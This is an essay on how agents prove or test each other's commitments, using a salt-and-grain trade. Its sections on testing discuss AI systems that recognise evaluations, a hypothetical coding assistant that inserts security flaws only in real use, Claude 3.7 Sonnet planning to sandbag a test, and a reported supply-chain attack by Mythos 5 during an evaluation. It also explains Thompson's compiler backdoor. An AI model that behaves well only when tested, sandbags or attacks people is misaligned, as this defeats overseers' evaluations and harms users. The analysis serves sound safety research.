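In a game with nothing to gain from cooperation, the waste can be much greater. Heller and Mohlin consider rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Being at level 2 reduces a player's payoff by 1, and being at level 3 reduces it by more than 2. Level-2 players always deceive level-1 players. Suppose 95% of the population is at level 2 and the rest are at level 1. The level-1 players lose to the level-2 players and average −0.95. The level-2 players beat level-1 players in one game in twenty and average 0 against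 each other, so they average 0.05 before the reduction of 1 and −0.95 after it. This population is stable, although everyone would average 0 if nobody had learned to deceive.

### Deceivers who pay to hide

Conditional cooperation can create an incentive to deceive, because someone who wants to exploit a conditional cooperator has to look cooperative. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) uses a simple game to show that the evolution of cooperation can favour deceivers, because deception makes cheats harder for cooperators to detect.

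Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Costly hide and seek pays*, simulate a special case of that model with three strategies:

- **Conditional cooperators** recognise a plain defector with probability *p* and then defect. Otherwise they cooperate.
- **Plain defectors** always defect and make no effort to hide it.
- **Deceivers** always defect too, but pay a cost γ in every encounter to pass for cooperators. The disguise never fails.

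Their payoffs are 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1 + *r* for cheating a cooperator, and −*r* for being cheated. Halving the sack game's payoffs gives *r* = 0.5, between the two values they simulate, 0.3 and 0.7.

In a large population where everyone can meet everyone and the original sack payoffs apply, cooperators can resist plain defectors if they recognise at least a third of them, the same threshold as before. Deceivers do better than cooperators if hiding reduces their payoff by less than 1. Plain defectors do better than deceivers because they avoid that reduction. When both conditions hold, cooperators displace plain defectors, plain defectors displace deceivers, and deceivers displace cooperators.

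If cooperators recognise every plain defector, we can calculate the population shares at which all three strategies have the same average payoff. Plain defectors get 0. Deceivers get 3 from each cooperator they meet and lose γ in every encounter, so they average 0 when cooperators make up γ/3 of the population. Cooperators get 2 from each other and lose 1 to each deceiver, so they average 0 when there are two deceivers for every cooperator.

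| Cost of hiding γ | Cooperators | Deceivers | Plain defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Doubling the payoff that agents give up to deceive doubles the share of deceivers. Deceivers need more cooperators to exploit to make up for this loss, and the share of plain defectors falls as the other two rise. In a population where everyone mixes, however, these shares would not last, because small disturbances grow into ever larger swings.

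Szolnoki and Perc instead placed up to 36 million players on a square grid. Each player played against four neighbours, and players tended to copy neighbours who did better. The three strategies could then coexist, replacing one another in waves that moved across the grid. With *r* = 0.3 and perfect recognition of plain defectors, increasing the amount deducted from deceivers' payoffs raised their share of the population until the plain defectors had died out. Further increases then reduced the deceivers' share. Above a deduction of about 0.4, only cooperators were left.

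When hiding lowers deceivers' payoffs more, they replace cooperators more slowly. The surviving cooperators then replace more of the plain defectors, leaving fewer to replace the deceivers.

Better detection can also fail to help cooperators. With *r* = 0.3 and a hiding cost of 0.2, raising *p* through much of its range reduced the number of plain defectors, but deceivers replaced them and the share of cooperators hardly changed. With *r* = 0.7, cooperators could take over the whole grid at an intermediate *p*, but shared it with both kinds of defector when *p* was higher.

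These results depend on the assumption that cooperators never recognise a deceiver. Szolnoki and Perc note that if cooperators could also see through the disguise, it would only lower the deceiver's payoff. In their simulations, a higher *p* improves detection only of undisguised defectors. A salt trader who screens out undisguised cheats may therefore end up dealing with more disguised ones.

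## Testing an agent's behaviour instead of reading its code

The salt trader can also judge a program by running it. If the grain trader gives her a copy of his program, she can tell the copy that her salt has arrived and see whether it sends the grain. Like the simulating programs, she can do this without understanding the code. But each run takes time and money, and a program might behave better in a test than in a real exchange.

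### Paying to simulate the other player

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer add one option to an ordinary two-player game. One player, the simulator, can give up a fixed amount of payoff to learn exactly what the other will do, and then chooses her best reply. The other player cannot simulate her, and his program either gets no information about being simulated or cannot act on it.

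In the sacks example, suppose the salt trader moves first and a program then acts for the grain trader. Simulating the program reduces the salt trader's payoff by *c*. Her payoff comes first in the table.

| | Program sends grain | Program keeps grain |
|---|---|---|
| **Sends salt blindly** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Simulates, then decides** | 2 − *c*, 2 | −*c*, 0 |
| **Keeps salt** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this a trust game. Without the middle row, neither trader sends anything, as in the earlier version where they move in turn.

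With the middle row, both players randomise in the equilibrium with trade. If he always installed an honest program, she could save *c* by sending her salt without simulating his program, and if she always did that, he would switch to a program that betrays her.

If he installs a betraying program with probability *b*, she expects 2 − 3*b* from sending blindly and 2(1 − *b*) − *c* from simulating, so she is indifferent when *b* = *c*. If she simulates with probability *s* and otherwise sends blindly, he expects 2 from an honest program and 3(1 − *s*) from a betraying one, so he is indifferent when *s* = 1/3.

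If simulating him lowers her payoff by *c* = 0.1, he betrays one time in ten and she simulates one time in three. She averages 1.7 and he averages 2, compared with 0 each without simulation. This kind of trade is possible as long as *c* is at most 2/3. Mutual distrust also remains an equilibrium, because if he always installs a program that betrays, she gains nothing by simulating it.

Lowering the cost of simulation makes the simulated player more honest but doesn't make the other player simulate more often. Her probability of simulating has to leave him indifferent between honesty and betrayal, and it doesn't depend on the cost because the cost isn't part of his payoff. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this holds in general, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium changes abruptly. How often she simulates depends on how tempting betrayal is. In their example, a company's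 AI assistant could earn the company $25,000 by managing a customer's savings honestly or $150,000 by stealing them. The customer simulates the assistant five times in six, at a cost of $7,000 each time, and the company betrays her 7% of the time.

They also prove that simulation helps when a lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, meaning that both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the second player could visibly commit to an action. In all such games except those with certain ties between payoffs, simulation creates a new equilibrium that is better for both players than any existing one, provided that simulating lowers the first player's payoff by a small enough amount.

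### When simulation lowers welfare

Simulation can also prevent cooperation that would otherwise have worked. In another example from the same paper, two partners can start a business that earns each of them 100. The second partner then puts the profit in an account with a four-letter password. If the first partner guesses the password, he gets 200 and she gets −10, but a wrong guess sends him to prison. Without simulation, he doesn't try, and the business goes ahead. If simulating her takes few resources, he could run a copy of her, learn the password and take the money. She can foresee this, so she refuses to start the business, and neither earns the 100.

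In games of pure conflict, only the simulator can benefit. In some other games, simulation hurts the simulator even when it is free and voluntary. Like the seller in Schelling's house sale, a simulator who can discover commitments gives the other player a reason to make them. In the paper's example, this can leave the simulator with a payoff of 1 instead of 2.

In some games, both players gain only if simulation has a moderate cost. The first player would refuse to play if the second always simulated, and the second would refuse if simulation cost too much to use at all.

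### Randomness that the simulator cannot predict

In these games, the simulator learns the other program's exact action, even if that program chooses at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers programs with a source of randomness that nobody else can predict, so the simulator learns only the probability of each action.

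This is enough to end trust in the sack game. Suppose the grain trader's program sends the grain with probability *h*. Once the salt trader has simulated it, she expects 2*h* − (1 − *h*) = 3*h* − 1 from sending her salt. She can't recover the cost of the simulation, so she sends whenever *h* is at least 1/3. He therefore has no reason to set *h* any higher, and at *h* = 1/3 he averages about 2.67 each time she sends. But her expected gain from the exchange is then 0, which doesn't cover the cost of the simulation, so she stops simulating and both traders are back at 0.

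The paper proves a similar result for any game in which the simulated player sees the other's move before acting, provided that he never picks a response when another would be better for both. It also gives ways around the problem, such as letting the simulator choose how much to trust the other player. In the paper's example, full trust earns each player 20 if the second is honest, but if he betrays her, the first player loses 100 and he gains 100. Partial trust earns each player 10 if he is honest, and a betrayal lowers her payoff to -25 and raises his to 25. If the second player's program is honest at least 88% of the time, the first player does best to trust it fully. If it were slightly less honest, she would switch to partial trust, and the second player's average would fall from about 29 to about 12. He therefore has a reason to keep the program honest 88% of the time, which leaves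 her enough profit to pay for simulations.

Unpredictable randomness also protects the business partner. If she generates her password at random, a partner who simulates her learns only that every password is equally likely.

The salt trader has another remedy if she can bind herself to a testing policy. Suppose she always runs the program once and refuses to send the salt if the program keeps the grain in that run, even if she believes it is usually honest. If the program betrays with probability *p*, independently in the test and in the real exchange, the grain trader's average payoff is (1 − *p*)(2 + *p*) = 2 − *p* − *p*². This is highest at *p* = 0, so the grain trader does best with a completely honest program.

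Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study a tester who commits to a testing policy before delegating a task to an AI system that may have conflicting aims. Testing can screen out a system that misbehaves during the tests. It can also discipline a system into behaving well in the real task, since that task might be another test. With enough tests, the tester can make either effect as strong as she likes.

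### Programs that recognise a test

A test constrains how a program behaves in the real exchange only if the program can't tell the two apart. Conitzer and Oesterheld argue more generally that an agent's uncertainty about which copy of itself it is can help cooperation. The simulation-based programs of Cooper and colleagues also depend on this uncertainty.

To see how much recognition matters, suppose again that a simulation reveals the exact action, but that a betraying program recognises a simulation with probability *w*. When it does, it sends the grain in the simulation and keeps it in the real exchange. Simulating now earns the salt trader 2(1 − *b*) − *wb* − *c*. This equals the 2 − 3*b* from sending blindly when

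*b* = *c*/(1 − *w*).

A betraying program gets the salt whenever she sends blindly and whenever it recognises her simulation, so it averages 3[1 − *s*(1 − *w*)]. This equals the 2 that an honest program earns when

*s* = 1/(3(1 − *w*)).

The next table uses a simulation cost of 0.1.

| Recognition *w* | Grain trader betrays | Salt trader simulates | She averages | He averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
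| 0 | 10% | 33% | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 67% | 1.4 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 25% | 83% | 1.25 | 2 |
| above 2/3 | always | never | 0 | 0 |

At *w* = 0.5, she simulates twice as often as at *w* = 0, but he still betrays her twice as often. When *w* is above 2/3, a betraying program earns him more than 2 on average even if she simulates it every time. He therefore always installs one, she keeps her salt, and even free simulations wouldn't help. A simulation exposes a betraying program with probability 1 − *w*, so betrayal is an undetectable deviation at *w* = 1, and the limit of 2/3 is the same as the requirement that traders recognise at least a third of disguised defectors.

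Some software behaves differently during testing than in later use, and it doesn't need beliefs or desires to do so. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars carried software that detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced emissions. It also describes HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing and began rejecting them months later.

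An agent can also use its memory to tell a test from a real situation. If a program knows that the salt trader runs exactly ten tests and remembers all ten, it can conclude that the next shipment is real. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) therefore points out that an agent also has to forget whether it has been simulated before. According to Chen and colleagues, a tester who can't commit to a policy gains nothing from testing an agent without such gaps in its memory.

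### What a thousand tests can establish

A developer can run many tests on software that many people will use. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues imagine a company that runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, releases it for 10,000 real tasks. The assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it prefers to insert security flaws into the code it writes.

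If a misaligned assistant inserted a flaw in 1% of tasks regardless of the circumstances, it would almost certainly fail at least one of 1,000 tests. If the assistant passed them all, the odds that it is misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant can recognise every test, it writes secure code in all of them and inserts flaws after release, so the company learns nothing about its intentions from the results.

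Suppose instead that the agent can't tell tests from real tasks at all, and that it values only the flaws it inserts after release. Its best policy is to insert a flaw in about one task in a thousand. It then has a 37% chance of passing all the tests, after which it inserts about ten flaws in 10,000 tasks. Testing therefore catches it most of the time and limits the damage if it gets through. If it valued writing secure code even a thousandth as much as inserting a flaw, its best policy would be never to insert one. These figures assume that the company notices every flaw in the tests.

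Between these extremes, the value of testing depends on what evidence the assistant has about whether a task is a test. If real tasks sometimes contain a sign that could never appear in a test, the assistant can insert flaws only when it sees that sign, and it will pass any number of tests. If the unmistakable signs instead appear mainly in tests, their absence suggests that a task is real, and the assistant may insert a flaw whenever it sees no sign. Some tests also lack a sign, so more testing then gives the company more chances to catch the assistant.

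In the trust game, selective betrayal brings no gain if the betrayer fails tests often enough. Suppose the salt trader tests a program before every exchange, and the program keeps the grain in a share Δ of real exchanges and, independently, in a share *r* of tests. Its average payoff is (1 − *r*)(2 + Δ), so betrayal brings no gain if *r* ≥ Δ/(2 + Δ). For a program that betrays in one real exchange in ten, this means failing at least one test in 21.

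### How often language models recognise tests

Developers rely on tests to decide whether a language model is safe to release, and researchers have started to measure how well models recognise these tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, a study by LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use.

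The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given a random test and a random real conversation, the model rates the test as more test-like 89% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model did best, so models released since may do better.

These scores measure what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, provided that the models answer honestly. The scores also depend on which model produced the transcripts, since every model judged those from Claude models to be more like real use.

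More realistic tests are harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave four models transcripts of the institute's everyday coding work and of ordinary tasks in its testing set-up. The models did little better than chance at telling them apart. However, when asked, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 could distinguish real use from the institute's tests for sabotage of safety research. The sabotage tests matter more for judging whether a model would betray its users.

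Researchers also count how often models mention, without prompting, that they may be in a test, and the rates vary widely. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw such remarks from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in up to a third of its runs, and Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training, according to Li and colleagues. But *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), which studied how models respond to hints about users' preferences, found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which studied models exploiting loopholes in tasks, found an extremely low rate.

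Models that rarely say they are being tested may still recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that all six represented test prompts differently from prompts in real use.

### Whether recognition changes what models do

Recognising a test does not always change how a model behaves, but it seems to have done so in a case that Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues reproduce. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment, and in its written reasoning it planned to give some wrong answers. It then described the situation in that reasoning as a possible test of ethical behaviour, and submitted the correct answers.

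Experiments that edit a model's written reasoning have had mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises two of them. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, while Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. The experiments measured different behaviour, and a model may still recognise that it is being tested after the remark is removed.

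Researchers can target a model's recognition of a test more directly by changing its internal activity. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. This shows that recognition can control behaviour, but they had trained the model to respond that way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which describes this work, also cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues (2026) that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently.

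None of these results gives a value for *w*, which would require knowing how often a model that would otherwise betray its user recognises a test and behaves well because of it. Even with a high AUROC, *w* could be 0 if the model never acts on what it recognises. But a tester who sees only good behaviour can't easily rule out a high *w*. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Anthropic reported in 2026 that an outside evaluator had declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

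Models can also make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated an incident in July 2026 in which Anthropic's Mythos 5, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, attempted a supply-chain attack against real people who had nothing to do with the task. Such an attack reaches its targets through software they rely on. The researchers add that some models say they are in a simulation even when they are in real use. They therefore recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model states in its reasoning that the situation is simulated. A tester who dismissed such behaviour would be assuming that the model never mistakes a real situation for a simulated one.

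## Proving that the program shown is the program that runs

A salt trader who has read or tested a program still needs to know that the same program will decide about the grain. Program equilibrium assumes faithful disclosure, and Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption. Several existing technologies can replace part of the assumption with evidence.

### From a program's text to a sack of grain

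The program she has read determines what happens to the grain only if five things are true:

1. The text she read matches the executable, which is the file that a computer actually runs.
2. The grain trader's machine is running that executable.
3. The executable's output operates the gate.
4. He can't replace the executable before it acts.
5. He has no other way to act, such as sending a driver to bring the grain back.

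Even the match between text and executable can fail without anyone noticing. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into an executable. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how a compiler can corrupt this translation and leave no trace in any source code:

1. An attacker changes a compiler's source so that the compiler recognises the login program of the Unix operating system and adds a secret password to it.
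2. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so the attacker adds a second change. It makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself.
3. The attacker compiles the altered source once and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. The attacker then removes both changes from the source.

From then on, compiling the clean source with the installed compiler produces another corrupted compiler, and every new login program accepts the secret password. A compiler could treat a proof-searcher the same way and turn honest source code into an executable that always keeps. The grain trader might not know, because the compiler's author could have planted the change. Thompson adds that the trick would also work in other programs that handle programs, or in a chip's microcode, where it would be almost impossible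 to detect.

Wheeler (2009) showed in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that a second compiler can expose the attack. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled its own source. A checker compiles that source with an unrelated compiler that she trusts. The result differs from the suspect compiler, because the two compilers translate differently, but it should behave as the source prescribes. She then uses it to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, this second result matches it bit for bit.

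Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including the large industrial compiler GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted one. The proof assumes that the trusted compiler translates the source accurately and that compiling is repeatable. It shows only that the executable matches its source, so someone still has to read the source.

If the grain trader's program is a neural network, its weights take the place of the executable. The salt trader can check that two files of weights are identical, but she can't easily check where they came from. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable training of AI models* points out that weights are generally not reproducible, so an auditor can't be sure that a given set of inputs produced them. Weights can also contain hidden back doors. Even with a perfect proof of which network is running, she may therefore know little about what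 it will do.

### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter it. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the hardware encrypts the protected memory, detects tampering, and produces an attestation, which is a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. Someone far away can check the attestation by tracing its signature to the chip's manufacturer.

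The salt trader computes the measurement of the program she has read and compares it with the signed one. If they match, she knows which program started on the grain trader's machine. For a neural network, the attested software must also check the weights it loads, or the launch measurement may not cover them.

The owner can still switch the machine off or start a different program on another one. The gate should therefore accept only commands signed with a key that never leaves the protected environment, and it should open at the agreed time unless it receives a signed "keep" command. Without that default, the grain trader could keep his grain by unplugging the machine.

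The salt trader now has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever built the gate. The manufacturer, or a thief who stole its signing keys, could certify a false measurement. Schlegel and Sun also list attacks that extract secrets from the timing of memory operations, the processor's predictions about which instructions come next, and patterns of memory access. Careful programming and techniques that disguise memory access reduce these leaks. But if an attack exposed a signing key or the key to the gate, the grain trader could pass off another program as the attested one. Because the machine is in his own warehouse, he has more opportunity to attack it than a distant hacker would.

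The loss of speed is small. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran language models with and without protection on Nvidia's B200 chips. Protection reduced the text produced per second by about 1–3% with well-configured software and by 30–40% with unsuitable settings. Training a model on eight chips was 10–13% slower with protection. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured losses of 4–8% on Nvidia's earlier H100 chips.

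Most of the delay comes from communication. Asad and Grunseid found that protection raised the time for each instruction sent to the graphics chip from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a synthetic test with 181 separate instructions per step, each step took 2.4 times as long with protection, but only 4% longer when the software sent all the instructions as one package. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Zhu and colleagues also found that data transfer was an important source of delay on the H100. Asad and Grunseid measured the delay but did not test whether the protection withstands attack, so the salt trader can't use their figures to judge how much to rely on it.

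Attested hardware could also provide the sealed environment that DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest for inspecting private code. Schlegel and Sun describe programs that run once and then verifiably delete their secrets. An inspection program built this way could report its verdict and delete everything else.

### Commitments and proofs of computation

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The grain trader adds random text to his program, computes a short fingerprint of the result, and sends only the fingerprint to the salt trader. She can't work out the program from the fingerprint, and he can't find a different program that matches it. When he later reveals the program, she knows it is the one he had chosen when he sent the fingerprint.

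If the traders exchange fingerprints of their programs before they exchange the programs, neither can tailor a program to the other's. They need no third party, only a fingerprint function that nobody has broken. But the fingerprint doesn't show that a trader will run the program he reveals. One trader can also refuse to reveal his program after seeing the other's, in which case she should keep her salt secret.

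A zero-knowledge proof of computation shows that a committed program produces a certain output from a certain input, and it can do so without revealing the program. The salt trader relies on the mathematics behind the proof and the software that checks it, rather than on a chip's manufacturer. The proof covers only the calculation, so the output still has to reach the gate. If the program makes random choices, the traders also have to fix the random numbers in advance. Otherwise the other trader could rerun the program until it printed "keep" and submit the proof of that run.

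These proofs are much slower than attested hardware. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) reported that existing methods could handle networks the size of GPT-2, an early language model, at 10 to 20 times the normal running time. For larger models, *DiFR* (2025) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) give times for older systems, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which presents a proof-of-training scheme, gives times for newer ones. The tests differed, so the times are only roughly comparable.

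| System | Parameters in the model | Time to produce a proof | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler by Chen and colleagues | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds per token | *DiFR* |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds per run | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds per pass | *DiFR* |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for a 512-token text | *zkLLMPoT* |

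A token is a word or part of a word, and a model normally makes one pass through its network for each token it writes. At 803 seconds per pass, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, so *DiFR* describes the approach as impractical for production. For the sack traders, a proof would take only a few minutes and barely delay the shipment if the model just has to print "send" or "keep", but it could take days if the model reasons at length before answering.

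Researchers are reducing the delay. With zkLLMPoT, proving a model with 104 times as many parameters took only 8.3 times as long. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the proof by network layer and links the layers with fingerprints, so many machines can work on the proof at once.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a much faster but less thorough method. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of the calculation, then reveals the ones along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, and checking the revealed values took about 12. The proof was 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. A verifier who checks only one path can miss a change elsewhere in the network.

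### Smart contracts and deposits

A smart contract is a program that a network of computers runs on a blockchain, a shared public record. It can hold money, and once it is in place, neither trader can normally change it alone. If the traders were exchanging two digital assets, the contract could hold both and release both or neither, so nobody could cheat. Although it can't hold physical goods such as salt or grain, it can hold a deposit.

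Suppose the contract asks each trader for a deposit *D* and takes effect only if both pay. A trader who sends a sack gets the deposit back, and one who keeps it loses the deposit. With *D* = 1.5, the payoffs become:

| | Grain trader sends | Grain trader keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Salt trader sends** | 2, 2 | −1, 1.5 |
| **Salt trader keeps** | 1.5, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |

A trader who breaks the promise to send loses the deposit, so sending is a best choice whatever the other trader does, as long as *D* is at least 1. The salt trader no longer has to know how the grain trader decides. She also risks nothing by offering her deposit, because the contract returns it if he doesn't pay his.

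This depends on whether the contract receives accurate reports about the sacks. Suppose it receives a report of cheating with probability *d* if a trader kept his sack, and with probability *e* if he sent it. Keeping saves him 1 but raises his expected loss from *eD* to *dD*, so sending is best if

(*d* − *e*)*D* ≥ 1.

If the reports catch half of all cheats and wrongly flag one honest trader in ten, the deposit must be at least 2.5. Honest traders then lose 0.25 on average to false reports and earn 1.75. If *d* is below 1.5*e*, any deposit large enough to deter cheating costs honest traders more than the exchange is worth.

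Unlike the disguise detectors considered earlier, these reports can arrive after the exchange. Even a small chance of catching a cheat is enough if false reports are rare and the traders can afford a large deposit, but no deposit works if nobody can ever observe cheating.

Whoever makes the reports may have a reason to lie. If the contract paid the grain trader's deposit to the salt trader whenever she complained, she could receive the grain and still claim that it never arrived. The contract can remove this incentive by destroying forfeited deposits. The traders could also ask an independent witness to make the reports, but the grain trader gains 1 by keeping his grain, so he would profit if he could buy a false report with a bribe of less than 1. Sun and colleagues describe the same problem for a mediator who certifies how an agent works and who can take a bribe without risk if no single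 agent can prove the fraud.

Sun and colleagues distinguish commitments that cryptography guarantees from "optimistic" ones, which rely on monitoring and penalties. Most working systems are optimistic because guarantees are slower and more complicated. But penalties fail when cheating occasionally brings a very large gain. They mention losses of $20 million from the exploitation of lopsided payoffs.

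The people who run a blockchain can also take advantage of its users. Whoever decides the order of entries can see pending ones, simulate their effects, and insert an entry just before or after them. If the traders submitted their programs openly on a blockchain, a grain trader with that power could read the salt trader's program before choosing his own. The traders would prevent this by first exchanging fingerprints of their programs.

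### A shared arena

The traders can also send their programs to a machine that neither of them owns, as in Tennenholtz's program game. Neither trader can then replace a program after submitting it, and neither has to show the other any code, because the machine can output only the result.

The traders don't have to submit their whole usual decision process. An AI agent whose weights nobody understands could write a short program that searches for proofs, and submit that. If that program alone controls the gate, it is the decision procedure for this exchange, so the other program only has to prove something about a few lines of code.

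Both traders now have to trust the arena's operator, who could read the files, change them or sell the result. Sun and colleagues compare such mediators to an auctioneer who sees every bid and then adds a fake one to raise the price. Attested hardware can restrict the operator, and zero-knowledge proofs can show that the announced result is correct, but the traders then depend on the assumptions behind those tools.

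The arena also has to control what happens to the sacks. If it only announces "both send", the grain trader can still leave his gate shut, and a promise to obey the arena is no more credible than any other promise. Either the gates have to open on the arena's command, or the traders have to leave deposits with it that they lose if they disobey.

### Building a new agent together

*Freaky Fairness*, which the user cousin_it posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2009, is about programs that read each other's source code and divide the gains fairly. One commenter asked how two AI agents meeting for the first time could prove what code they run, and suggested that each might have to rebuild itself from scratch while the other watched. Alternatively, the agents could design a new agent together, watch its construction, transfer all their resources to it and shut down. The commenter called the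 technology behind both methods "secure joint construction".

Another participant asked for a version precise enough to program, and the commenter offered this model:

1. Each player gives a construction service the text of a program.
2. The service builds one machine for each different text it receives.
3. Each player chooses whether to transfer their resources to a machine, which then makes all of that player's moves.
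4. The machines, together with any players who transferred nothing, play the original game.

In the sack game, the resources are control of the gates. Suppose both traders submit a program that opens both gates if both traders have handed over control and otherwise keeps them shut. If both hand over control, each gets 2. If the grain trader keeps control of his gate or submits a different program, the joint machine keeps the salt, and he gets at most 0. Handing over control is therefore an equilibrium.

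This model assumes that the construction service is honest. If the traders build the machine themselves, each can rely on what they saw instead of on the other's word. But Thompson's compiler shows that watching may reveal little, since two honest builders can use a corrupted tool. The traders also have to agree on a program, and each has to know that the other has handed over everything that matters.

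The post mainly claimed that programs could reach a fair and efficient equilibrium in any game where players can transfer payoffs. In 2011 cousin_it added that a reader had found a mistake, which made the result apply much less widely. *Freaky unfairness*, another discussion of the subject, includes a counterexample in which a group of players gains by deviating together, although one participant denied that it contradicted the original claim. Neither the mistake nor the counterexample affects the equilibrium for two traders who hand over their gates.

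### Commitments that nobody disclosed

Even if the salt trader has perfect proof that a certain program is running and controls the grain trader's gate, the grain trader may have made other arrangements. For example, he may have hired a driver to intercept the cart, or already sold the same grain to someone who will collect it on the road.

A secret payment can also defeat a deposit. If a rival merchant has promised the grain trader 2 for not delivering, the trader earns 3 − 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 by keeping his grain and losing a deposit of 1.5, compared with 2 by sending it. The deposit would have to be at least 3 to deter him, but the salt trader doesn't know about the payment, so she has no reason to ask for that much. Where people can open accounts under several names, she may not know how many other parties there are. Sun and colleagues warn that software agents can take on false identities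 more easily than people can.

Proofs of what is running can't easily rule out such arrangements, because it is much harder to prove that something is absent than that it is present. An attestation shows that one machine is running a certain program, but it doesn't show that the machine's owner has no second machine.

If the salt trader knew how much computing power the grain trader had, she could ask him to devote all the power the agreed program doesn't need to puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, leaving none for a second program. But he might have hidden hardware or a faster way to run the agreed program, and he could hire a driver without using a computer. Hidden arrangements matter less if the arena or a joint machine already holds the grain, because the salt trader then only has to check that the sack is there and that nobody else has a claim to it.

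### Proving an unfair demand first

Honest proof can benefit one trader at the other's expense, even if there are no hidden arrangements. Suppose the grain trader installs a program that sends his grain 40% of the time if the salt trader's program always sends, and never sends it otherwise. He proves this to her before she chooses her own program, and he can no longer change his.

If she always sends, she gets 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 on average, and he gets 3 − 0.4 = 2.6. If she doesn't, she gets at most 0. A salt trader who takes the best option available accepts, and he earns 0.6 more than he would in an equal exchange. He hasn't lied, and the better his proof, the less reason she has to hope that he will give in.

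Sun and colleagues report that learning agents can settle into this pattern, with one agent proposing contracts that give it nearly all the gains from cooperation. The researchers expect real agents to compete to move first, for instance by jamming the channel that carries the other side's commitment. If both sack traders commit to the unfair program at the same time, neither program always sends, so both keep and both traders get 0.

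The salt trader can defend herself by refusing such offers. She faces the same choice as the responder in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the responder can accept or leave both with nothing. In a LessWrong discussion that MinibearRex opened, one commenter argued that the proposer has an advantage only if the responder uses a terrible way of making decisions. If the grain trader expects the salt trader to refuse any unequal exchange, he has no reason to demand one, because he would get 0 instead of 2.

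She can accept his demand three times in four and still hold his average to 0.75 × 2.6 = 1.95, slightly less than he would get from an equal exchange. When she meets the unfair program, she averages 0.15 instead of 0.2, so she loses very little.

She could also commit first, or submit her program without looking at his. If he knows she will submit a proof-searcher whatever he shows her, he gains nothing from his unfair program.

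These defences work only if he knows about them before he commits. Once he has installed the unfair program, she gains 0.2 by accepting, so she has a reason to announce that she never gives in and then give in anyway. Her announcement isn't credible unless she can prove how she decides. The traders may also disagree about what is fair. If each refuses anything below what they consider their fair share, both can end up with 0, even if they are honest and their proofs are perfect.
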